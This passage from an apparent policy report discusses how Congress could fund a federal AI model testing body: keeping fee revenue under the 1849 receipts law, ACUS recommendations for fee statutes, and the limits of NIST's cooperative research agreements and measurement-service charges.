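Congress must also decide whether the tester can keep the money. An 1849 law requires agencies to send money they receive to the Treasury unless another statute makes an exception. Congress can put the fees into a separate account and vote each year on how much the agency may spend, or it can add them directly to the agency's budget. It can also set a time limit on spending them. If the tester had to give up unspent fees at the end of each fiscal year, it could not build the reserve it would need when a large developer left. ACUS advises Congress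 to settle these points in the fee statute, along with the formula, waivers, penalties for late payment and any expiry date.

Since 1986, federal laboratories have been able to take a company's money by signing a cooperative research and development agreement with it, so a laboratory could accept funds from an AI developer without a new law. Under such an agreement, the laboratory can contribute staff and equipment, and it can accept, keep and use the company's funds for a specified research project. NIST uses these agreements and required them from companies that joined the AI safety consortium it set up in 2024.

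The agreements are a poor substitute for a fee because each company decides whether to sign one and how much to contribute. They are also meant for research, so they suit jointly developing a new test much better than routinely checking a finished model. Developers could therefore most easily pay for test development, where Khan is most worried about their influence.

NIST can also charge for measurement services under a separate law, and it bills customers for calibrating their instruments. A model test that a developer requests might qualify, but no court has considered the question. Neither arrangement could finance a programme as large as the one in the worked example, because a developer that didn't want to pay could decline the test.
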